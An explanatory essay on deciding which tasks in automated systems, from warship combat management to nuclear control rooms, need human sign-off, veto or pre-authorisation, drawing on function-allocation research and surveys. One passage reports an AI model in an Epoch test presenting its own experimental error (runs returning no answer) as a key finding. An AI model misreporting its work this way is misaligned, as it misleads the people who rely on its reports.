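# Deciding which tasks in an automated system need human approval

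## What it means for a task to stay with humans

Automated systems defend ships, balance power grids and run nuclear plants, but most wait for a person to do or approve part of the work. Designers, commanders, regulators and legislatures decide which tasks stay with people, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by leaving an old arrangement in place. They may keep a task with people because the machine does it too badly, or because a law, a profession or the public does not allow the machine to act alone, even though it does the task well enough.

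The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a function that a person used to do. Few real systems are entirely manual or entirely automatic, though this definition can suggest that those are the only options. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's remark that automated systems rarely leave the operator nothing to do.

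### Six tasks for every object on the screen

A warship's command centre is a good place to see how people and machines divide work, because the same few tasks recur for every object the sensors pick up. The crew use a combat management system, software that collects readings from radar and other sensors and helps the crew interpret them and act. Its basic unit is the track, which records the position, speed, type and allegiance of one outside object, such as an aircraft or a boat. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, a 2009 chapter by de Greef and Arciszewski from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes six tasks for each track.

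Correlation joins sensor readings over time into a single track. Classification determines what type of craft it is, and identification determines whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Threat assessment estimates how much danger the craft poses to the ship or to friendly units. This is a separate task because a hostile craft may not intend to attack. Engagement covers deciding to use some degree of force and carrying out that decision. Monitoring is continuous because identification depends on factors such as height, speed, manoeuvres and whether an aircraft keeps to its air lane, and a change in any of these can change an earlier identification.

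*A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, an earlier paper by de Greef and Arciszewski (2007), lists seven identification labels rather than three: pending, unknown, friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspect and hostile. A pending track is one that nobody has examined yet, while an unknown track is one that somebody has examined without finding enough information to identify it. More staff or a faster machine would clear the pending tracks, but only better information helps with the unknown ones.

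The Dutch researchers give no fixed list of which of the six tasks a machine may finish by itself. They set the degree of automation for each task and each track, so a machine might identify an airliner in its usual lane while an officer deals with the small fast boat nearby. A newer TNO design, described in *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), specifies which kinds of action need approval when one operator supervises several uncrewed boats on naval surveillance. The software gathers and filters the sensor data, makes a first interpretation of each contact with its reasons, and ranks the possible actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but waits for the operator's approval before any action that is critical to safety or could escalate a confrontation.

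Of the six tasks, this design gives the machine correlation, monitoring, and most of classification and identification, though the operator can call up the unfiltered data and correct the result. The system waits for a person before engaging. Threat assessment is shared, with the machine offering a judgement that the operator can refine. The design is still a concept. Two naval experts tried the first interfaces and two more tried the combined version, which shows little more than that the idea makes sense to practitioners.

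If all six tasks stay with the crew, some of the work may not get done, and this is easy to overlook. De Greef and Arciszewski found some evidence of this in a trial with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. The subjects used a simulated combat management system in scenarios of about 20 minutes that were designed to be demanding. In the harder scenarios, which involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack, more tracks were waiting for a first identity and the subjects took longer to respond to signals. Yet they did not rate their workload any higher. The researchers think the subjects kept the work comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk from everything outside it. One subject admitted that he should have rated his workload five, the top of the scale, for much of the time, because he had not got all the work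 done. The evidence is limited, since only eight people took part and the researchers designed the trial mainly for another purpose.

### Sign-off, veto and permission in advance

A task here is a piece of work whose result somebody could hand over or check, such as the identity of one track, an opened valve or a launched missile. Engineers designing a system usually speak of functions. In function allocation, they assign each function to people, machines or both, with aids such as Fitts's list, an old comparison of what people and machines each do better. Hawley and colleagues treat function allocation as the dominant question about human performance in automated systems. A reserved task is one that a person must do, or must approve before the system carries it out.

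Approval comes in several forms, which differ most in what happens when nobody answers. Under sign-off, the system does not act without a person's recorded approval. Under a veto, the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it in time. Suppose an officer is busy with another contact when a missile appears on the screen. Under sign-off, the ship holds its fire until the officer responds, however long that takes. Under a veto, it fires when the time runs out, which saves the ship if the missile is real but shoots down an airliner if the contact was misidentified.

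Designers do not always distinguish approval from a veto. The boat design of van Tuijn and colleagues includes a mode called human-approved execution, in which the system acts after explicit approval or once a visible countdown expires. In the countdown case, the operator has only a veto. Elsewhere in the same paper, escalatory actions wait for approval with no countdown. The design also allows critical tasks to be locked to human-approved execution for the whole mission, so that nobody can switch them to autonomous operation. On a literal reading, even a locked task would go ahead if the operator let the countdown expire. Anyone who buys or regulates such a system should ask what it does if the operator doesn't respond, rather than rely on the word "approved".

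Pre-authorisation is approval that a person gives in advance for a defined class of actions, within stated limits of time, place and target or equipment. For example, a commander might permit automatic fire at incoming missiles, within a certain range, for the length of one watch. The person who grants this approval has made a decision and can be held to account for it, but the decision covers a type of case and is made before any particular missile, or airliner mistaken for one, appears.

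*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes a related device from the Dutch naval work, the "working agreement", in which the people who will use the system set a lower and an upper bound on its automation beforehand. This keeps the machine from taking over responsibility that they never meant to give it. The division of work can shift from minute to minute within those bounds. Like pre-authorisation, an upper bound lets people make their decision at a calmer moment, but it is broader because it limits how much the machine does on a task without necessarily naming times or targets.

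### Ten steps and four stages

The best-known way to describe the levels between manual and automatic control comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of these vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. Each level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does and how much say a person keeps. The scale is now used in almost every field that uses automation. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a version that Sheridan published in 1992, summarized below.

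| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator does everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the operator asks |
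| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report |
| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the operator |

Sign-off is step 5 and a veto is step 6. The steps are not evenly spaced. Moving from step 2 to step 3 only shortens the operator's list of options, but moving from step 5 to step 6 means the system goes ahead, instead of waiting, when the operator doesn't answer. A task at any of the first five steps counts as reserved, because nothing happens until a person acts. Pre-authorisation has no step of its own, because the scale describes a single decision and leaves out when permission was given. A pre-authorised system might run at step 6 or 7 within the stated limits and drop back to step 5 outside them.

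A single number also leaves out a good deal when a job has several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four successive classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They thought the choice mattered because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an officer may go from making identifications to approving those made by the system.

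The ship's six tasks fit the four stages fairly well. Correlation and much of monitoring belong to acquiring information. Classification, identification and threat assessment are analysis. Engagement covers the last two stages, deciding to use force and using it, and sign-off comes between them. A combat system could find a track, classify it, label it hostile, rank it as the most urgent threat, pick a weapon and prepare to fire without human help, then stop until someone pressed a key and do the rest automatically. Engagement would still be a reserved task even though every stage was highly automated.

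This is why "how automated is it?" and "does it need approval?" are separate questions. It also means that a person who approves only the last step depends on all the earlier ones, as the American Patriot air defence system shows. According to Hawley and colleagues, Patriot units successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. The same report describes an unacceptable number of engagements against friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 war, and attributes them to misclassified tracks, an error at the analysis stage. An operator approving each shot based on the same wrong label would have caught the mistake only if they had some other reason to doubt the label.

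Levels can also change while a system is running. Sheridan distinguished shared control, in which the person and the computer handle different parts of the job at the same time, from traded control, in which one takes over from the other. The main question in shared control is who does which tasks, while in traded control it is when to hand over and when to take back. In Hawley and colleagues' example, a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode for a ballistic missile attack is trading control. That switch can serve as a pre-authorisation if somebody has specified which targets it covers and when it lapses, but without those limits it only removes the sign-off.

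### The Dutch levels, and a misleading word

The Dutch naval scheme has only four levels. Unusually, the machine and the officer work on the same tracks at the same time, and the system stores the machine's picture of the surroundings separately from the officer's. Because the machine always produces an answer, the levels differ only in what the system does with that answer.

At the lowest level, ADVICE, the officer does the task and can look up the machine's answer with a key press. At CONSENT, the officer still does the task, but the machine compares the two pictures and flags any differences. At VETO, the machine does the task and alerts the officer to its actions, and the officer can intervene. At SYSTEM, the machine takes over the task entirely. VETO could match either step 6 or step 7 of the ten-step scale, a difference that would matter to a crew, because its description sets no waiting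 time between the alert and the action.

Most authors use "consent" for approval before action. In aviation research, for example, "management by consent" means that the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to agree. At the Dutch CONSENT level, the officer decides and the machine checks the officer's decision. If the officer has already labelled a track hostile and the machine reaches the same conclusion, it gives no signal (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007). "Sign-off" is therefore a safer term for the arrangement in which the machine waits for approval.

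The scheme has no level that matches step 5. The next level above CONSENT is VETO, where the task passes from the officer to a machine that acts unless somebody stops it. In Dutch terms, a reserved task is therefore one whose working agreement sets the upper bound at CONSENT.

That bound matters because the Dutch design lets the machine take on more work under pressure. de Greef and Arciszewski describe two kinds of trigger, the first of which responds to general overload. In the 2007 paper, the system learns how long an officer usually takes to acknowledge a signal and treats a slower response as a sign of overload; for one officer the average was 32.9 seconds and the threshold 35.9. The 2007 test on recorded data was only partly encouraging, and the later work adds other measures, such as the number of tracks and how many of them are ambiguous. The second trigger responds to a single case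 that the crew have missed, such as a hostile missile that has come within a certain distance and that nobody has engaged. In a trial with naval personnel, the version that shifted work in this way performed clearly better than the fixed version under heavy load, and the subjects reported no difference in workload or trust.

The safety net activates when a person has failed to answer. The software can then either fire the missile or sound a louder alarm, but the limit the crew agreed on beforehand determines whether it is allowed to fire.

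### Able to do it, and allowed to

de Greef and Arciszewski state two conditions for handing work to a machine, almost in passing. It must be possible to automate the work, and "humans must be willing to delegate the responsibility as well". The first condition fails where there is a technical limit: no available machine performs the task well enough, or nobody can show that one does. The second fails through institutional reluctance, where a machine could do the task well enough but law, professional culture, liability, habit or public feeling keeps it with people. Either can fail without the other. A crew might gladly hand over the sorting of ambiguous small boats and find that no software does it reliably. The same crew might have a system that can aim and fire without help, and serve in a navy that insists on an officer's decision for every shot. Better sensors and software could move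 the first task to the machine, while the second would stay where it is until the navy changed its mind. Both conditions can fail at once too, and then a better machine may only bring the reluctance into view. From outside, all of these cases look the same, since in each of them the system stops and a person has to act.

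## Dividing the work and comparing people with machines

The first step in finding out why a system waits for a person is to list its tasks and judge how well a person and a machine would each do them. Designers often skip this step. Whoever picks the equipment then decides by default which tasks go to people and which to machines, and changing that later means changing hardware and software.

### Fitts's list

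In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, in a report on air navigation and traffic control. It is the oldest aid that designers still use to divide the work. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022), a study of control room modernisation at nuclear plants, reprints the list. Fitts judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. He judged machines better at responding fast, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation),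 and doing many things at once.

A designer needs only a description of the task to use the list, which helps early in a project, when there is no equipment to test and no crew to watch. But Kovesdi and colleagues gather several complaints about it. People and machines usually cooperate on a job, so few jobs belong wholly in one column. The right split depends on circumstances that no general list covers. When designers automate everything they can, people get only the leftover tasks. The list is also more than seventy years old, so some of the tasks Fitts reserved for people may no longer belong there. Defenders usually reply that the list is still a useful starting point, and later methods did grow out of it. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, note that many specialists think the list should not be used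 as a simple decision aid.

A machine can also be better than a person at a task that both do badly. A designer who knows only which column the task belongs in can't tell whether either of them does it well enough.

### Splitting the plant into functions

Research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, produced a fuller procedure. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), which engineers usually cite as NUREG/CR-3331, sets out an orderly series of decisions to replace habit and intuition. Pulliam and colleagues thought intuition had worked tolerably well for simpler machines. Early carmakers could take a new model from concept to road test in 6 to 18 months, the designers drove cars themselves, and the industry had some thirty years of trial and error before mass production.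 A nuclear plant takes years to build, its designers don't operate it, and no single designer knows all of it.

The team begins by splitting the plant into functions. A function is something part of the plant does that yields an identifiable product, which can be material or informational. Producing steam is one function, and keeping the grid dispatcher informed is another. The team starts with a few large functions and keeps dividing them until, for each one, it can name an engineering solution, a division of control between people and machines, and a workable arrangement for the crew.

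It must also list the states the plant can be in, such as normal running, refuelling, testing and various kinds of failure, and the changes between them. These show when something will need controlling. For example, a ventilation system may run the same way for months and then have to seal off a building after a radiation leak.

A team can correctly divide a plant's work into functions in more than one way, and its choice affects what a later approval rule will cover. If the team treats "respond to a leak" as one function and requires human approval for it, an operator has to approve everything from closing a damper to evacuating a building. If the team divides that function further, it can require approval for the evacuation alone.

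### Two scores for every task

Pulliam and colleagues replaced Fitts's single comparison with separate estimates for the person and the machine. They pointed out that people and machines are both very good at slowly sorting objects by size, and that neither is well suited to weighing many conflicting values.

Their allocation matrix is a square chart. Human performance runs from unsatisfactory on the left to excellent on the right, and machine performance runs from bottom to top. Each function is a point on the chart, and the region it falls in determines what the team does next.

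The strip along the bottom of the chart contains functions that machines perform unacceptably, so these go to people by default. The strip down the left side contains functions that people perform unacceptably, and these go to machines. The strips cross in the bottom left corner, where neither is good enough. The team should redesign a function that falls there, or keep it only as a last resort. The paper's example is piloting an aircraft in the early days of flying.

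Everywhere else, either a person or a machine could do the job. Towards the lower right, the person is substantially better, so the function goes to a person unless some other consideration overrides that preference. The same holds for the machine towards the upper left. In the middle region along the diagonal, the difference in performance is small, so the team can decide on other grounds, such as cost, what the workers prefer, and whether there is a proven design to copy.

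### Assignments that are mandatory from the start

The team doesn't begin by comparing performance. It first asks whether something else has already decided the matter. In slightly shortened form, the questions for each function run in this order:

1. Must a machine do it? If so, can one?
2. Must a person do it? If so, can a person?
3. Is the function too large or too mixed to assign? If so, split it and start again.
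4. Would a machine do all of it clearly better, or would a person?
5. Should some steps within it go to the machine and the rest to a person?
6. Would giving it to the crew keep them occupied, interested or informed?
7. If nothing has decided it yet, what do cost and preference suggest?

The team must automate a function when the conditions would harm people, when the task demands speed or analysis beyond human ability, when law or regulation requires a machine, or when safety policy requires the function to start without waiting for the operators. If no adequate machine exists, the team must divide the function differently or find another engineering solution.

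A person must perform a task if a law, regulation or labour agreement requires it, or if people need to keep control of basic policy, including whether the plant runs at all. A person must also perform it if automation is infeasible, which in this method includes unreasonable cost, late delivery and poor reliability.

Pulliam and colleagues place all four grounds in the same region of the matrix, the strip marked unacceptable for automation. That region therefore includes both a valve that a union contract reserves for its members and a diagnosis that no machine can make. Only the fourth ground concerns what machines can do, and it mixes ability with price. The matrix is adequate for designing a control room, since the designers must provide for an operator whichever ground applies, but it is a poor record for anyone who later wants to know whether a better machine would change the decision.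 A team that uses it should write down which ground applied as well as the region.

The paper holds that people must keep ultimate control of what they build, but it allows an exception for some automatic safety systems, which operators can watch but only partly control. It still counts these systems as assigned to people, at the level of design, policy or regulation, because the people who designed and built them hold the control. This is close to pre-authorisation, except that the decision may stand for the life of the plant.

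### Three plant tasks with invented scores

The 1983 method has no numerical scale, on the grounds that none would be reasonable when each axis combines many things that are hard to measure. The scores below, which run from 0 to 10, are invented to show how the reasoning works and do not describe a real plant. A score below 4 is unacceptable, and a lead of two points or more counts as a clear preference.

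| Task | Person | Machine | Region | First assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the reactor within seconds | 2 | 9 | Unacceptable for humans | Machine |
| Diagnose an unfamiliar fault | 6 | 3 | Unacceptable for automation | Person |
| Switch a routine pump | 8 | 9 | Middle | Other criteria decide |

The team doesn't need to compare people with machines for the reactor shutdown. Automation is mandatory because the shutdown has to happen faster than a person can reliably respond, and suitable equipment exists. An operator can still have a button to shut the reactor down if the automatic system fails. Requiring human approval for the automatic shutdown would be a mistake, because the system would then have to wait for a person to react.

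Diagnosis consists of several tasks. Pulliam and colleagues divide mental work into eight areas: sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting it, storing and retrieving it, deciding, responding and controlling. A machine could collect the readings, filter the alarms and look up similar faults while a person decides which explanation to believe. The machine's score of 3 is also the number in the table most likely to change. If a new program scored 7, diagnosis would move into the middle region, and performance would no longer be a reason to keep it with a person. Somebody would have to show that the score was justified, which is hard for faults that nobody has seen before.

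The machine is slightly better at switching the pump, but the team might still give the job to the crew. The crew are already there and paid for, and switching equipment by hand helps them keep track of what the plant is doing. The paper recommends this only for tasks that both sides do well and that are neither demeaning nor too difficult. In an emergency the crew may have far more urgent work, so the team might let them switch the pump in normal running and have the machine do it at other times.

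The cut-off matters as much as the scores, because two teams could agree on every score and still disagree about which assignments are negotiable. If the team had called only scores below 2 unacceptable, the shutdown would be "machine preferred" and the diagnosis "human preferred". Both tasks would initially be assigned the same way, but an argument about cost could then overturn either assignment.

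### Testing the assignment and recording the reasons

The steps described so far produce a proposal. Pulliam and colleagues say that earlier methods stopped there, and that their own main addition was a second phase that tests the proposal and sends failures back.

A small panel does the work. An engineering psychologist chairs it, and its members come from equipment design and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment). Experienced operators should be on the wider design team. The panel may face several hundred decisions in each round, so it spends only a few minutes on each function and accepts a plausible first answer. If the members can't agree, the chair decides, even against the majority, and records any important disagreement.

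The second phase is stricter, and the panel keeps an assignment only if it is reasonably certain that the assignment is sound. The panel asks whether operators can meet the mental demands of the task, whether they can still do so given stress, shift length, noise and crew organisation, and whether the balance of cost is acceptable. It then checks staffing and training, whether operators will know enough about the state of the plant, and whether the job will satisfy them. It considers the mental and physical demands of each function alone and then of all the functions together in each state of the plant, because a crew that can manage any one of ten tasks may not manage all ten at once.

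The panel also asks, for every function left with people, what happens if the operator does nothing and whether automation could keep the plant stable in the meantime. It is much easier to ask these questions during design than to discover the answers later.

The panel should record the options it considered, the one it chose and its reasons. An inspector can see which valves are manual in a finished control room, but not why they are manual or what the designers rejected.

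American nuclear regulators took up this concern with process. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for staff reviewing an applicant's human factors work, includes a step on function allocation. Kovesdi and colleagues describe nine criteria in the guide. Reviewers check, among other things, that the applicant followed a structured method that can be repeated when the plant changes, has a technical basis for each assignment, and has defined every function given to people, including those with automation as a backup. The guide doesn't specify which tasks to automate.

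### No cookie cutter

Pulliam and colleagues wrote that no simple algorithm or decision rule could settle the division of work. Designers cannot identify all the variables or measure many of those they do identify. Most decisions involve a value judgement, such as safety against power production, and there were few reliable data on how people perform mental tasks. An international expert group also concluded, in the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), that no single, fully deterministic solution was possible.

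Their answer is that specialists from several disciplines who work systematically and write down their reasons will judge better than equipment designers working alone without a system. That is plausible, but the 1983 report offers little evidence for it. Its demonstration covered the heating and ventilation system of Grand Tower No. 2, a hypothetical plant the authors had assembled from parts of existing designs. A panel scored the assignments on uncalibrated scales, and the authors filled in arbitrary values for three of the six tests. They recommended trying the method on a real design. Nearly forty years later, Kovesdi and colleagues still listed the shortage of real-world cases in the United States among the problems with existing guidance.

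The record outside nuclear power was worse. The company that developed the nuclear method also studied the histories of recent weapons and equipment purchases for the US Department of Defense. Defence regulations explicitly required function allocation as a step in design, yet Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, report that they "could not find a single case" in which designers had done it systematically across a whole system.

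They blame the lack of a recognised method. This explanation suited a company that was developing one, and it is probably incomplete. The longer report by Pulliam and colleagues says that several methods were already available and that the field also lacked a professional tradition of making these decisions. If so, publishing another method wouldn't be enough, as the authors admit. They also wanted a body of specialists and an archive of past assignments, so that each project team could learn from earlier ones.

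Given the defence finding, the fact that a task is manual is weak evidence that anyone decided it should be. The finding doesn't show that the resulting systems divided the work badly. Pulliam and colleagues observed that designers tended to automate whatever was easy to automate, including things people do better, and to leave the crew with the most burdensome tasks.

### The work that is left over

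A deeper problem with comparing people with machines one task at a time is that handing over one task changes the others. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, the best-known critics on this point, reject the idea that a machine can take over one part of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged.

Pulliam and colleagues had already given a good example. An automatic device keeps the coolant level constant in part of a reactor system. When a small leak begins, the device replaces the lost coolant from the reserves. The level looks normal, so the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator first responds by calling for more coolant from the reserves, which are already empty. The device does its task correctly, but by keeping the level normal it removes the sign that would have warned the operator.

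The two scores in the matrix therefore depend on the team's other decisions. In the invented example, the person scored 6 at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. Part of that ability comes from handling pumps and valves every day. If the team automates all the routine switching, the score may fall to 4, even if the diagnosis task itself stays the same.

The 1983 method includes a partial remedy. After the first round of assignments, the panel reviews the tasks it gave to machines and may take some back if the crew would otherwise lose track of what the plant is doing. The published description of the method concedes that little information is available for this judgement early in a design, when changes are easiest. The IAEA group added that automation should fail gradually where possible, so that operators don't suddenly have to take over work they have seldom practised. Both measures are sensible,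 but they correct a task-by-task comparison after it has been made. A more cautious team would compare whole jobs by considering what the operator would do all day under each proposed division.

Comparing one person with one machine also leaves out the crew. Joe and colleagues argue that allocation methods neglect trust, communication, leadership and some people's tendency to make less effort in a group. Suppose a regulation requires a team of people to carry out a function. The team may still do it badly if poor leadership keeps them from working together. Automation raises different problems, since it doesn't respond to leadership and communicates clumsily with people.

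This criticism is fair about the method's emphasis but somewhat overstated. Joe and colleagues say that the tests in the 1983 method don't explicitly consider social factors, but the second test has a checklist that includes team structure, relations within and between groups, supervision and channels of communication. However, the method has no way of estimating how much these factors matter, and the panel considers them only after making its first assignments. Joe and colleagues don't provide an estimate either. They support their argument with examples, but report no trial in which attention to social factors led to a better division of work.

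### What later research added

NRC staff revisited function allocation in a literature review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, published on 31 December 2025. New reactor designs rely more on automation and on physical processes, such as natural circulation, that cool the core without human action, so the staff examined whether research since 1983 gave the agency reason to update its guidance.

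The review reduces function allocation to two questions, which it credits to the 1983 report. The first is whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and the second is whether it is achievable. The answer is seldom yes to both, so people and machines share most tasks. The summary is useful, but it omits a question that the 1983 method includes, which is whether human performance is mandatory. This omission is serious for anyone deciding which tasks need approval, because the law may require a person to perform a task that could be fully automated but doesn't have to be for safety.

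The reviewers searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. Screening by title left 2,088, screening by abstract left 638, and a quick look at the full texts left 164. The final set, including works found through other papers' reference lists, came to 123. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers left out the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 items, which weakens the search. They name function allocation and levels of automation as topics of that size. They relied on the reference lists to fill the gap and found 102 further items, of which 44 qualified. They also left out research on driving because they judged its tasks too different from running a nuclear plant.

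More than 39 percent of the 123 sources described purely qualitative methods, nearly 25 percent described quantitative ones, and most of the rest mixed the two. Quantitative methods appeared about five years later on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the matrix, quantitative methods can change an assignment during the work. In one scheme for assembling a device, software first divides the steps between a person and a robot according to what each step demands. It then gives the robot more steps if the person slows down or makes too many errors, and returns them once the person recovers.

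Few of the papers mention Fitts by name, but most still follow his division, giving detection and routine work to machines and decisions to people. Of the 123 papers, 111 discuss ways to keep people involved, and all of these favour flexible assignments over fixed ones. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* also reports overwhelming support for a moderate level of automation, which it equates with steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

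That last finding is less helpful than it sounds. Those steps are sign-off and a veto, and if nobody answers, the action is blocked under sign-off but goes ahead under a veto. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved also say that only a person should decide when the risk is high, which fits sign-off but not a veto. The finding is also based on a count of recommendations, not on measured results, and papers that share Fitts's assumptions will tend to recommend similar things.

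The reason given for leaving decisions to people is that current machines can't develop and exercise judgement. In Fitts's terms, this is a claim that people are better than machines at judgement, and it can go out of date. According to the same review, some newer systems already match or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human. If machines come to match or exceed people at judgement too, a team that follows the 1983 method will have to move decisions up the chart, unless one of the other three grounds for a mandatory human role applies.

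## Telling a technical limit from institutional reluctance

When asked why a system waits for a person, people usually cite a technical limit, such as software that isn't ready or sensors that miss too much. Sometimes that is true. It is also the safest answer, and easier to give in a meeting than "our pilots would hate it", because it sounds like a plain fact and offends nobody.

The 1983 nuclear method does little to distinguish technical limits from institutional reluctance, because it puts an inadequate machine and a union contract in the same region of its chart. An organisation that confuses the two may waste money on a better machine when the obstacle was a contract, or may get people killed by dropping human approval when the machine was inadequate.

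### Three kinds of technical limit

The simplest technical limit is poor performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested for it by giving six language models 11 realistic tasks based on its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored each output against the requirements it sets for employees, so a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

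*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts those outputs as failures because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of them if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, which someone who read only the write-up might well have believed.

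*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the same result from a later round with newer models. None of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI ability. Epoch had newer models to test within weeks, so anyone who reserves a task for people because models fall short should put a date on that reason. The tasks come from one small research group, and the people who set the standard also do the jobs, which may make them strict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises another Epoch test, in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

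A machine may also perform well without anyone being able to show it. Suppose a regulator will let a system act alone in a certain emergency only if it is 95 percent confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, which here means 30,000 emergencies without a failure. A large fleet can eventually accumulate that many cases of a daily task, but an emergency that happens ten times a year worldwide would take 3,000 years. Simulation can supply the missing cases, but it covers only situations that somebody thought to simulate.

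Defenders of human approval tend to forget that the same arithmetic applies to people. Nobody has watched operators handle 30,000 such emergencies either. People's long general record of coping with surprises is a fair reason to favour them at first, but it doesn't measure how well they handle these emergencies. A machine's failure in actual tests is a stronger reason to reserve a task for people.

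The remaining limit is a lack of information or of a connection. A ship's software can't allow for a promise that a fishing skipper made over the radio if nobody enters it. Landry (2021), in *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems*, makes a stronger claim about the safety task of keeping enough margin to respond to a sudden event. In Landry's example of a car following a truck, a computer can work out the gap that would prevent a collision if the truck braked as hard as possible. But a wide gap lets the road carry fewer cars and invites other drivers to cut in, so somebody has to judge how likely the truck is to brake. Landry thinks a machine would struggle to estimate that likelihood, while drivers do it routinely, and concludes that the task must stay with a person.

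That conclusion comes from reasoning about what information machines can have, not from a trial, and driverless taxis now set their own following distance in ordinary traffic. This is why it helps to state such limits precisely. If the machine lacks a particular measurement, a sensor or a data link may remove the limit without any improvement in its "judgement".

### Six kinds of institutional reluctance

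A task can also stay with people after the machine has become good enough. The reasons leave different traces and yield to different remedies.

| Reason | How it usually shows | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bar | Someone can cite the statute, licence condition or contract clause | An amendment or a waiver |
| Liability | Lawyers and insurers object more than operators do | A settled rule on who pays and who answers for errors |
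| Professional identity | Doing the task is part of being a pilot, a doctor or an editor | Status and careers for people who give it up |
| Habit | Nobody can say who decided it, or when | Someone asking |
| Distrust after failures | People cite a particular accident | Proof that the cause is gone, and some time |
| Principled objection | People object even to a machine that makes fewer mistakes | A change in moral views, if anything |

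Real cases mix these reasons. Legislators may write a technical limit into law, and the law may then outlast the limit. The American rule that keeps a person in nuclear launch decisions has both legal and moral aspects. Distrust after failures is at first based on evidence. Crews who saw the Patriot missile system mislabel friendly aircraft in 2003 had good reason to doubt its next label. Such distrust becomes reluctance only if it remains after engineers have fixed the cause and shown that the fix works.

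Concern about how they look to others can make people rely less on AI, even in low-status work. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension, which depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how far they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse, although no rule prevented them from following it. The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be among surgeons or air defence officers, who have more status to lose but would also be held more accountable for ignoring good advice.

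Principled objection is the hardest of the six to identify because people with different reasons use the same words. The nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures it by agreement with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The statements deliberately omit expected results such as civilian harm, but a respondent who objects only because they expect the machine to hit the wrong people could still agree with all three. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) instead sorts people's written explanations by whether the writer weighs drawbacks and benefits or appeals to a rule. This gets closer to people's actual reasons but still depends on how they choose to express themselves.

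### Would the objection survive a better machine?

A more direct approach is to ask people whether they would still object if the machine outperformed humans. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School did this for 940 occupations in their working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025). *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar presentation by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), describes the design. Each of 2,357 American adults read the official descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. They first considered whether AI, with its current capabilities, should take over the core tasks, then answered again imagining AI that could outperform people at those tasks at a much lower cost.

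Under current capabilities, a majority supported automation in 30.0 percent of occupations (95 percent confidence interval 27.1 to 33.0). With the better and cheaper machine, that share rose to 58.3 percent (55.1 to 61.5). The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* tells business leaders that acceptance will follow as their models improve.

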